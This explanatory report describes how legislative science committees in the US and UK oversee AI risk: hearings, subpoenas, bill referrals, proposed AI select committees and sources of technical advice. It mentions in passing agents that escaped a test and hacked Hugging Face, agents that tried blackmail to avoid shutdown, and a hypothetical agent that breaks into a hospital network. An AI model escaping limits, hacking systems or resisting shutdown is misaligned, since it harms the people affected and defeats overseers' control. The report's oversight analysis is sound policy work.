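# Legislators, science and technology committees and AI risk: how they can be engaged and what legislatures have done

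## What a legislature's science and technology committee can do

A science and technology committee is a small group of legislators responsible for research, technical standards, the agencies that deal with them and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Legislatures divide their work among committees because several hundred members cannot each read every bill or question every official. Members hear witnesses, ask for documents and publish what they find. In the United States they also rewrite bills before the rest of the chamber votes on them. In the United Kingdom they try to influence ministers through questions and published criticism instead of working on bills.

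AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI will cause large-scale harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of it is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

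AI risk concerns legislatures because private companies build the models and, where no statute applies, decide for themselves what to test and disclose. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that government testers see a model before its release, or that anyone hears of an incident. Making cooperation mandatory requires a law. The speed of AI development has made the issue more urgent. On 30 November 2026, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to improve AI. Burnham replied by reading from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, told him it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

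### The powers, one by one

A committee's most visible power is to hold hearings. The US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (House Science) sets out its procedure in its rules for 2025 and 2026, printed in the Congressional Record's *Publication of Committee Rules* (2025). The chair announces a hearing at least a week ahead, and witnesses file written testimony 48 hours before they appear, where practicable. Each witness has five minutes to summarise it, and then members of the two parties take turns to ask questions, for five minutes each. Five minutes is very little for a technical subject, so the right to send written questions afterwards matters a good deal. Members may send them to witnesses for ten days after a hearing, and the answers go into the record.

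Much depends on who testifies at a hearing. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) shows that when a subcommittee took up the administration's AI plan on 14 January 2026, it heard one witness, the White House science director Michael Kratsios. The British equivalent of a hearing is an oral evidence session. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses for the afternoon session on 13 October 2026, at which MPs put the warnings of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees directly to representatives of both companies and of Google DeepMind and Meta.

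Committees get most documents by asking for them. They can also issue a subpoena, a formal order to testify or hand over papers, with a legal penalty for refusal. Since 2015, the chair of the House Science Committee has been able to issue one alone. The chair must notify the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, and should consult them a day ahead if practicable, but the ranking member cannot block the subpoena. Roll Call's *Checking the House Science Committee's New Subpoena Power* (2015), written by a research-grant holder, expressed alarm at the change. Not every committee chair has this power. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reported in its 2026 guide to congressional committees that Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate's commerce and science committee, was still seeking it.

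UK committees have the power to "send for persons, papers and records". According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, this power does not extend to ministers or to other MPs and peers. Committees rarely invoke it formally against anyone else, and rely instead on goodwill and on witnesses' fear of looking evasive.

Writing to a minister takes very little effort and puts the answer on record. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked him what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish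 his answer. A minister can answer such a letter without saying much. When Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation that month, Narayan (2026) replied within a week, enclosed a newspaper article he had written and promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

An inquiry is a longer investigation of one subject. In the UK it usually opens with terms of reference and a public call for written evidence, which anyone may submit and the committee may publish and cite. The committee then hears oral evidence and publishes a report with recommendations. The government has undertaken to reply within two months where possible, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, though replies often come late. House Science can also publish investigative reports. A majority of the committee must approve each one, and members who disagree may attach their own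 views. The administration is not bound by any comparable promise to reply.

The two systems differ in the power their committees have over bills. In the House of Representatives, the Speaker refers each new bill to the committee or committees responsible for its subject. The chair of House Science then passes it to a subcommittee, keeps it for the full committee or takes no action, and most bills go no further. If the chair takes up a bill, members hold a meeting called a markup, where they amend the text and vote on whether to report it, meaning send it to the full House. The chair must publish the text 48 hours beforehand, and any three members can force a recorded vote. A majority of the committee must be present to report the bill. The majority's leaders then decide whether the House votes on it. For the bill to become law, the Senate must also pass identical text and the president must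 sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

### Authorising money and appropriating it

House Science writes laws, called authorisations, that create agencies and programmes or set their duties. An authorisation supplies no money. A different committee drafts appropriations, the separate laws that permit agencies to spend, usually for one year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) traces the formal separation to 1837, when the House barred appropriations for purposes that no earlier law had authorised, because long policy debates were delaying spending bills.

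An authorising committee can still influence funding. It may write a figure into its bill, which appropriators may not exceed under the chamber's rules, or it may leave the amount open by authorising "such sums as are necessary". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* describes these clauses as guidance on a suitable level of funding.

The hold is weak in practice, because Congress made the rule for itself and can set it aside. The Congressional Budget Office found that $461 billion of the appropriations for 2022 went to activities whose authorisations had expired. House Science could give a permanent legal basis to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and authorise $50 million a year for it, but appropriators could still provide only $10 million. They could also keep the centre running if House Science never passed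 a bill on it. Anyone who wants an agency to do more about AI risk therefore has to persuade both the committee that authorises its work and the one that funds it.

UK select committees examine what a department spends, but they neither authorise nor appropriate.

### Standing, select and informal

House Science is a standing committee, which means that it is permanent and that the rules of the U.S. House of Representatives assign it a subject area, called its jurisdiction. That jurisdiction covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. Other committees can also claim jurisdiction over AI.

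The two countries use the term "select committee" differently. In Congress it means a committee that a chamber creates for a particular subject, often for a limited time and without power to write bills. Exceptions include the House's Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which dates from 1977 according to the chamber's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. In Britain most select committees are permanent. A departmental one has up to eleven members, all backbenchers (MPs who hold no government post). When a government bill needs detailed amendment, the Commons normally appoints a separate public bill committee, which includes a minister and disbands when it has finished.

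Until 2026 the obvious British counterpart of House Science was the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which shadowed the department of the same name. In July the new Burnham government announced that it would abolish the department and split its work among three others (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). The committee has since gone back to an older title, the Science and Technology Committee. Its official remit has shrunk to the Government Office for Science, while the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee shadows the enlarged business department (Research Agenda, *Science committee to go back to its old remit*, 2026). But select committees can usually report on matters outside their immediate remit. Both committees have the same kind of powers, and neither amends bills.

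Legislators also form groups that resemble committees but cannot issue a subpoena, hold a markup or claim a formal reply from the government. A caucus in Congress is a voluntary association of members who share an interest. The nearest British equivalent is an all-party parliamentary group, which outsiders often help to run. The Big Innovation Centre's *AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025), for example, lists the centre's chief executive as secretariat of the group on AI. Party leaders sometimes appoint a task force to study a subject and report by a set date. A party working group does similar work for one party only, usually in private. Any of these groups can shape what members think, and a task force's recommendations may later appear in bills.

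### Who decides what happens

In Congress, the chair decides most of what a committee does. The chair of the House Science Committee calls meetings, approves every investigation that carries the committee's name, and picks the bills that get a markup. The ranking member controls a third of the committee's budget for minority staff and travel. The minority may call its own witnesses on at least one day of any hearing, but it cannot compel anyone to answer a letter.

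The experience of Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, shows how much the gap matters. The title of the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) indicates that in October 2026 she was still pressing two cabinet secretaries to comply with earlier requests. In November her party won control of Congress and she announced a bid for the chair. Eight days later, she told agencies, companies and individuals to preserve all their records, in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). She had no more legal power than in October, but the recipients could now expect her to have subpoena power in January.

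Ordinary members can question witnesses for five minutes at each hearing, submit written questions afterwards, and propose amendments at markup. Amendments are the most valuable of these, since a member who cannot get her own bill scheduled may still be able to attach its main clause to somebody else's. Staff do much of the work that outsiders never see, such as reading tips, suggesting witnesses, drafting questions and negotiating the wording of bills. On the House Science Committee, each party employs its own staff.

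British committees are more collegial. The parties share out the chairs roughly by size, the whole House elects most of them, and members choose inquiries together. Chairs generally try for unanimous reports, because ministers find it harder to dismiss a report as opposition politics when government backbenchers have signed it. The permanent staff serve the whole committee, which can also hire specialist advisers, often academics, by the day.

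### An unreported accident

Suppose a developer called Larkfield loses control of an AI agent during an internal test. The agent gets into a hospital group's network and shuts down its booking system for a day. Larkfield tells the hospitals it was an outage and tells nobody else. No national law requires it to say more. Some months later, a former Larkfield engineer writes to a committee.

In Washington, House Science staff interview the engineer and draft a letter to Larkfield, which the chair signs. If the company's reply is uninformative, the chair can subpoena the test logs. Larkfield's lawyers may object that the logs are privileged, but under the committee's rules the chair decides whether to accept common-law privileges, subject to appeal to the committee. They may also argue that the demand falls outside the committee's jurisdiction or serves no legislative purpose, and a court might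 have to settle that. If Larkfield still refuses, only the full House can vote to hold it in contempt, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would then decide whether to prosecute.

Suppose the committee gets the logs and the chief executive testifies under oath. The committee then knows what happened, but it cannot fine Larkfield or order it to stop using the model. It can mark up a bill that requires developers to report serious accidents to CAISI, and House Science has already advanced one bill on AI incident reporting. If the new bill includes penalties for companies, the Speaker may well also refer it to a second committee, which can block it by not acting. If the bill passes the House and Senate and the president signs it, CAISI will have a new duty, but appropriators will still need to fund the staff who read the reports.

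All of this depends at first on the chair's interest. If the chair does not care about the engineer's letter, the ranking member can write to Larkfield and publicise any failure to reply, but little else will happen until the majority changes.

In London the engineer's letter goes to a select committee, whose chair writes to the minister to ask what rules apply. None requires a report, and *Guardrails for growth* lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee opens an inquiry and invites Larkfield to give evidence. Most companies accept such invitations because refusing looks bad. If Larkfield declines, the committee can issue a formal summons and then ask the House of Commons to order attendance, as Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* describes. The Institute for Government reports that committees are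 generally accepted to have no power of enforcement, and an executive who lives in California faces even less risk of consequences. An early general election would end the inquiry unless a new committee chose to revive it.

The committee can still report on what the engineer and other witnesses have told it, and recommend a legal duty to report accidents. Ministers then have to reply, but they can reject the recommendation. If they agree, the government drafts a bill and a public bill committee goes through it line by line. Members of the select committee can table amendments, but only as individual MPs, and a government with a majority can vote those amendments down.

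## Which committee is responsible for AI risk

No single committee of Congress is responsible for AI risk. Both chambers divide work among their committees using lists of subjects that predate the AI industry, and one AI bill can involve half a dozen of those subjects. The choice of committee matters because the chair of the committee that receives a bill has a lot of influence over what happens to it.

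### How a bill reaches a committee

In the House, the Speaker refers bills on the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who compares each text with the committees' lists of subjects and with past referrals. If a bill covers several subjects, the Speaker names one committee as primary and sends the bill to the others "in addition". Each committee then works only on the parts within its jurisdiction.

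The Senate shares bills between committees much less often than the House does. It normally sends the whole text to the committee responsible for the bill's main subject, and sharing a bill usually requires every senator's consent.

A bill's text determines which committees it is referred to, so drafters choose their words with committees in mind. A bill that tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a testing standard for AI models goes to the House Science Committee. If the sponsor adds a clause that bars companies from selling a model that fails the test, the House Energy and Commerce Committee can claim jurisdiction too. If the bill includes criminal penalties, it would also go to the Judiciary Committee. Sponsors sometimes drop a clause they want in order to keep a bill away from an unfriendly chair.

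An investigation can be much less closely related to a committee's subject than a bill must be. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, put 16 questions to the company and announced an investigation by the subcommittee on disaster management, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). That subcommittee would have struggled to claim jurisdiction over a bill to regulate OpenAI.

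### The map in Congress

AI risk falls to so many committees because the government's means of reducing it belong to many agencies. One agency tests models, another licenses chip exports, another helps to defend hospitals and power companies from hackers. The Future of Life Institute's guide for congressional staff, dated May 2026, gives the main divisions:

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
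|---|---|---|
| Research and technical standards, including NIST and CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Commercial regulation and consumer protection | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Federal courts and the Justice Department | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Civilian cyberdefence | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
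| Military uses of AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Export controls on chips and models | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |

The most important difference between the chambers, shown in the top two rows, is that the House splits AI testing and the regulation of AI companies between two committees, while Senate Commerce handles both. House Science is the House committee that knows the government's model testers at CAISI best, but it has little power over the companies whose models they test. It can tell CAISI to develop a test, but a law requiring a company to take it is mainly a matter for Energy and Commerce, which has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorising committee in Congress, according to the guide. In the Senate, the Commerce chair can take a bill that combines testing with penalties through a single markup.

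The other committees each have authority over something that a serious AI law might need. The Judiciary committees deal with the courts where victims of an AI accident would sue. The Homeland Security committees oversee the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would help respond to an AI-driven attack on infrastructure such as a water system. The Armed Services committees write the defence bill that Congress passes every year, so members often try to attach stalled AI proposals to it. According to the institute, the bill for 2025 required "positive human actions" before the use of nuclear weapons.

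The bureau that licenses chip exports is part of the Commerce Department, but House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking write the export control laws it applies. When Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, wanted to question the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in early December 2026, she had to write to the chairs of both Senate Banking and Senate Commerce. She proposed a joint hearing on 17 December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026).

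Party leaders can also override the usual division of responsibility among committees. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in 2026 that he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie, on AI, the Miami Herald reported. In November, House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of a briefing by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. According to Democrats cited in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026), their party had no part in the decision.

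### H.R. 9925

A bill from July 2026 shows how the division affects a member of House Science. H.R. 9925 would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to its official title, and the House rules use almost the same phrase to describe the jurisdiction of Energy and Commerce. The bill was referred to Energy and Commerce, and in addition to Science, "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925* (2026), an entry on a bill-tracking site.

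A member of House Science who wants to strengthen a bill like this one can amend it in committee only if her chair schedules a markup. She can then offer amendments to the parts that fall to Science, such as how CAISI should test a model or what research it should fund. She cannot use the markup to raise the fines on companies, because those fall to Energy and Commerce.

House Science also cannot advance the bill alone. Even if it approves its part unanimously, the bill normally waits until Energy and Commerce has acted. Energy and Commerce can more easily advance the bill without Science. Once it reports the bill, the Speaker can give Science a deadline, after which the bill moves on even if Science has not acted.

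Often the additional committee never holds a markup. Its staff negotiate changes with the primary committee's staff, and the two chairs then exchange letters in which one gives up the chance to amend the bill and the other agrees that this sets no precedent. So a Science Committee member may do best to get her wording into those private negotiations, which her chair controls.

She has a few other options. She can ask a colleague on Energy and Commerce to offer her amendment there. Some members sit on both committees, including Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House Science subcommittee on research and technology. She can propose an amendment for debate in the full House, though the Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, usually decides which amendments members may offer. She can also sign a discharge petition, which removes a bill from a committee that has not acted on it if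 218 members sign.

A legislator can instead write a narrower bill. One that deals only with NIST should go to the House Science Committee alone. That is how the committee came to advance the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would give a government testing body a basis in statute. But such a narrow bill can do little to make companies cooperate.

H.R. 9925 will lapse unless it becomes law before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. A sponsor would then have to reintroduce it, and a new Speaker would refer it to committee.

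### The proposals for a new committee

Several Democrats want Congress to stop relying on the existing division of committee responsibilities. In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate and asked for a select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. The committee would have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to produce legislative recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He wrote after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could destroy humanity. Gallego argued that Congress need not settle the experts' disagreements about timing and probability before it acts. Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar call on 29 September, as Keith reported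 in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026).

House Democrats had started on a plan of their own. LaCasse, citing Politico, names Bill Foster and Ted Lieu as its leading supporters and describes Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, as open to the idea. The likely obstacle was that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI would have to support a rival committee.

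The Democrats' midterm victory made the question part of a leadership contest. Senator Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader and made AI central to his campaign. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men that the Senate was acting too slowly and should "consider" a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up. He added that it could complement the existing committees (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). Senate Democrats were by then openly debating how to legislate quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

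Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper by proposing a joint committee instead, with members from both chambers. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that he wanted it to develop bipartisan legislation and hear from a range of experts, and wanted the existing committees to have a stronger role in oversight. Schumer did not take up the idea. His spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs on an agenda for January. Those chairs have the most to lose from a new panel, because it would compete with them for witnesses and publicity, and for jurisdiction if it could write bills.

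The three designs differ in how hard they would be to set up. A majority of the House can create a select committee by passing a resolution, so Jeffries would need only his own party. In the Senate, opponents can hold up such a resolution with unlimited debate unless 60 senators vote to end it, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Both chambers must agree to create a joint committee, and joint committees seldom have the power to report bills. The major exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1977.

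### Does divided responsibility cause the delay?

The argument for a new AI committee is that Congress acts slowly because AI falls under several committees and none is in charge, and that a dedicated committee would speed it up.

Van Hollen said that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. That is true of AI in general, which affects farms, schools and banks, but less true of AI risk. A law that made frontier developers test their models and report accidents would fall mainly to two committees in the House and one in the Senate. Supporters of a new panel can reply that the harms concern other committees too. A model helping someone make a pathogen would concern the committees on health and homeland security, and a foreign government stealing a model would concern the intelligence committees. That seems right for a comprehensive law, but Congress could pass many narrower laws without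 one.

It is more doubtful that the division causes the delay, though Schumer's record gives the idea some support. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* recounts that in 2023, as majority leader, he asked every committee to work out how AI affected its jurisdiction and predicted a package of bills within "months". Sprunt (2024) reported that by May 2024 he had given up on a single package and left the committees to proceed separately. After the White House proposed a blueprint for federal legislation in March 2026, The Center Square found that no federal framework had got out of committee in either chamber.

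This explanation fits the Senate less well, because Senate Commerce has the combined jurisdiction that the House lacks and it produced no framework either. In 2024 it did approve a narrower bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) a basis in law. Senate Commerce was the only committee to handle the bill, and the industry backed it. The committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists sponsors from both parties.

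The bill still failed. Ted Cruz, who was about to become the committee's chair, saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. At the markup he had proposed replacing its text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything like it, but no other senator supported the amendment. According to Axios (2024), he and a few other Republicans then kept the bill out of the legislation that Congress had to pass before the end of the year. Its sponsors introduced it again in early 2026 (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026). Clearer committee responsibility would not have helped them, because the obstacle was a powerful senator who disagreed with the bill.

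Disagreement may also explain most of the rest. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found that in September 2026 members of Congress felt growing pressure to act but could agree on little. Van Hollen partly shares this diagnosis. He told reporters that the Senate "moves like a glacier", but according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026), he also blamed procedures that let bills stall when powerful companies oppose them. A new committee would leave those procedures in place.

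When members agree, they can work across committee lines without a new committee. Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote jointly to the White House to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. House Democrats set up a party commission on AI in December 2025 and made the senior Democrats on House Science and on Energy and Commerce ex officio co-chairs, according to the Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). Neither effort could amend a bill, but both brought together members whose committees would later have to work on the same bill.

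A new panel could still be useful because its members would have time to learn the subject and its hearings would be public. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes Schumer's private forums of 2023 as a serious mistake. But a new panel would take months to staff, while existing committees could begin in January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) had already collected lawmakers' plans to investigate AI companies, chips and data centres by late November.

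### Space in 1958, climate in 2007

The House has twice created a select committee for a new and urgent technical problem, with very different results.

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The following March, the House set up a Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration with the power to write bills. The majority leader, John McCormack, chaired it, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, was its senior Republican. President Eisenhower proposed a civilian space agency on 2 April 1958. The committee opened hearings on 15 April, the House passed its bill on 2 June, and Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA on 29 July. That month the House also voted to replace the select committee with a permanent one, the Committee on Science and Astronautics, which is now House Science.

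This is about as fast as Congress ever moves on a new subject, and it is the best evidence for a dedicated panel. But conditions were unusually good, since both parties wanted a law, the president had sent a draft, and the bill created an agency instead of restricting an industry. As part of the reform, the House also gave the new permanent committee jurisdiction over the National Bureau of Standards, the predecessor of NIST, which had belonged to the committee now known as Energy and Commerce. The split that sent H.R. 9925 to two committees therefore dates from the last time the House created a committee for a new technology of this importance.

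In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming because she wanted faster action on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce and represented a district near Detroit with a large car industry, saw no need for another panel. As a concession to the existing chairs, Pelosi agreed that the committee would have no power to write bills. Under Edward Markey it held dozens of hearings, and in 2008 it voted to subpoena the Environmental Protection Agency for documents on greenhouse gases.

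The main climate bill came from Energy and Commerce. After the 2008 election, House Democrats replaced Dingell as the committee's chair with Henry Waxman. Waxman wrote the bill with Markey, who by then also chaired one of the committee's subcommittees. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Republicans let the select committee expire when they took over the House in January 2011.

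The change of chair probably helped the bill more than the select committee did, although the same election also brought in a larger Democratic majority and a president who wanted a climate law. Markey's hearings may have helped him draft the text, but they could not get it past Dingell and had no effect on the Senate.

Gallego's proposed panel would have bipartisan leadership, like the 1958 panel, but would produce recommendations, like the 2007 one. Unless the Senate also gave the panel power to report bills, a bill based on its findings would still go to Senate Commerce for markup. In the House, the bill would go to Energy and Commerce, with an additional referral to Science.

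## How committees get technical advice

Few legislators have a scientific background, so a committee considering an AI bill has to rely on other people's expertise. Witnesses are the most visible source and often the least independent, because the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that built it. Congress had the same problem with space and nuclear projects. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took their advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A chair can also invite a company's critics, but each member then has only five minutes to test two opposing accounts.

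Committee staff have longer to study a subject, and they answer only to members. One field experiment found that a legislative staffer could persuade legislators where a lobbyist could not. But committees employed 38% fewer people in 2015 than in 1981, and some committees dealing with science lost an even larger share, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 review of Congress's scientific advice. A temporary body such as the House's 2024 AI task force can gather expertise, but its staff move on once it has reported. Many aides are also unsure how to use AI themselves. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told House appropriators that people in every training session "feel behind".

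### The Office of Technology Assessment

For 23 years Congress had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in October 1972, largely because members were tired of depending on the president's experts to evaluate his projects.

A committee chair could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), alone or on behalf of the ranking member or a majority of the committee. Most requests came from the chair and ranking member together, according to OTA's *The OTA Legacy*. OTA's staff checked whether they could answer the question and whether both parties wanted the answer. The director then took a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties.

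For each major study, OTA assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask the panel to agree, and its staff remained responsible for the conclusions. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board had to authorise its release. The process took one to two years. The finished report compared options and left the choice to Congress.

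Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy target. It cost about $22 million a year and had few defenders among the public. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, conceded that it had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, proposed moving most of its staff to the Congressional Research Service on a budget of $15 million. His plan failed, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

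The charge of duplication looks weak in hindsight, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), one of the agencies Packard had in mind, did not publish a technology assessment until 2002. The complaint that OTA was slow was fairer. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. If a study of frontier AI took two years, the models it described would no longer be in use when it was published.

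The third complaint was bias, and any office that advises on AI risk would face it too. In 1984 OTA published a sceptical study of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, and government weapons experts disputed the technical analysis. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director defended it. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said much later that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". OTA's board had equal numbers from each party, but this did not protect OTA from the suspicion that it worked for the Democrats, who controlled the House for all but the last nine months of OTA's existence.

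Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the agency by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. At the House Science Committee's *Experts Needed* (2019) hearing that December, Michael McCord, who co-wrote the National Academy of Public Administration's review, said the review had not recommended a revival because Congress had declined to attempt one for almost 25 years and he doubted support would last. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported. That is less than a third of OTA's last full budget, even before adjusting for inflation.

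### What Congress uses instead

GAO, Congress's auditor, now does most of what OTA did. Its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). That is close to OTA's staff of about 200, although part of the GAO team's job is to audit federal programmes. GAO has also tried to give advice faster. Besides full assessments, it publishes two-page "Spotlights" that take three months, and it answers some members' questions within a day. GAO believes it has "substantially closed" the gaps in advice that the 2019 review identified.

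GAO itself has reached this conclusion, and its funding is getting tighter. Brown (2026), the acting head of GAO, told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that the agency's budget has been flat since 2024 and that its request for 2027 would leave it with 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 financial year. Brown also listed every GAO technology assessment since 2019. Several concern AI in medicine, weather forecasting and other fields, but no title mentions frontier AI or loss of human control.

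The closest is an April 2025 assessment of generative AI, which covers unsafe systems among five risks to people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that GAO could say little for certain about these risks, partly because developers do not disclose some key technical information. The old OTA law lets a majority of the board subpoena witnesses and documents, a power that GAO lacked, so a revived OTA could at least try to compel an AI company to explain its tests.

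Short reports go out of date too. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (September 2025) on AI agents cited a test in which agents had tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and raised the question of how to monitor such systems. It also cited a study in which the best agent completed only about 30% of software tasks by itself. A year later, committee chairs were writing letters about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and hacked another company. A member who had read only the Spotlight would have expected this kind of risk, but much later. In May 2026, GAO began a fuller study of how AI has changed what cyberattackers can do, according to its *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*.

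The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, is quicker. Its analysts brief members, answer their questions in confidence and publish short explanations of current issues. The CRS's selected list, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on 20 November, includes recent work on AI agents in cyberattacks, AI and biosecurity, and whether antitrust law allows AI companies to cooperate on safety. The CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, explains the president's June executive order on advanced AI.

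The Congressional Research Service (CRS) does not recommend policy. Its two-page brief on the government's dispute with Anthropic, *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), defines frontier models, summarises the lawsuits and lists questions for members, such as how restrictions on one company's models might affect other companies' incentives to invest. This is useful to an aide with an hour to prepare for a hearing, but she can't use it to judge whether a company's safety test is any good. Neither CRS nor GAO runs such tests, so Congress relies mainly on CAISI, which belongs to the executive branch. A similar dependence on the executive branch led Congress to create OTA.

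### Britain and the European Parliament

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with private donations, and Parliament took over its funding a few years later. It is much smaller than OTA was but, like OTA, makes no recommendations. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a research summary of a few pages that draws on interviews and that outside reviewers check. Doctoral students write many POSTnotes during placements of about three months. A board that includes MPs, peers and outside experts oversees the work.

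The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) can cover a new subject cheaply, but it has far less capacity for original analysis than the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had. Its AI briefings in early 2025 were about mental healthcare. For AI risk, members can read Rough's 2026 briefing.

British researchers also approach Parliament directly. In July 2026 a group from Oxford told MPs that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. The next day, the Commons science committee published a report with similar conclusions about dependence on foreign technology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The briefing almost certainly came too late to shape the report, though the researchers may have reached the committee earlier by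 other routes. The charity Sense About Science organised the event, and public research money paid for the group to attend.

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) gives politicians a larger role. Its members are MEPs from the Parliament's committees, who choose subjects and commission studies, often from outside contractors. Contracting lets the panel draw on specialists from all over Europe without employing them, but the quality of each study depends on the contractor. The panel's secretariat also writes short papers.

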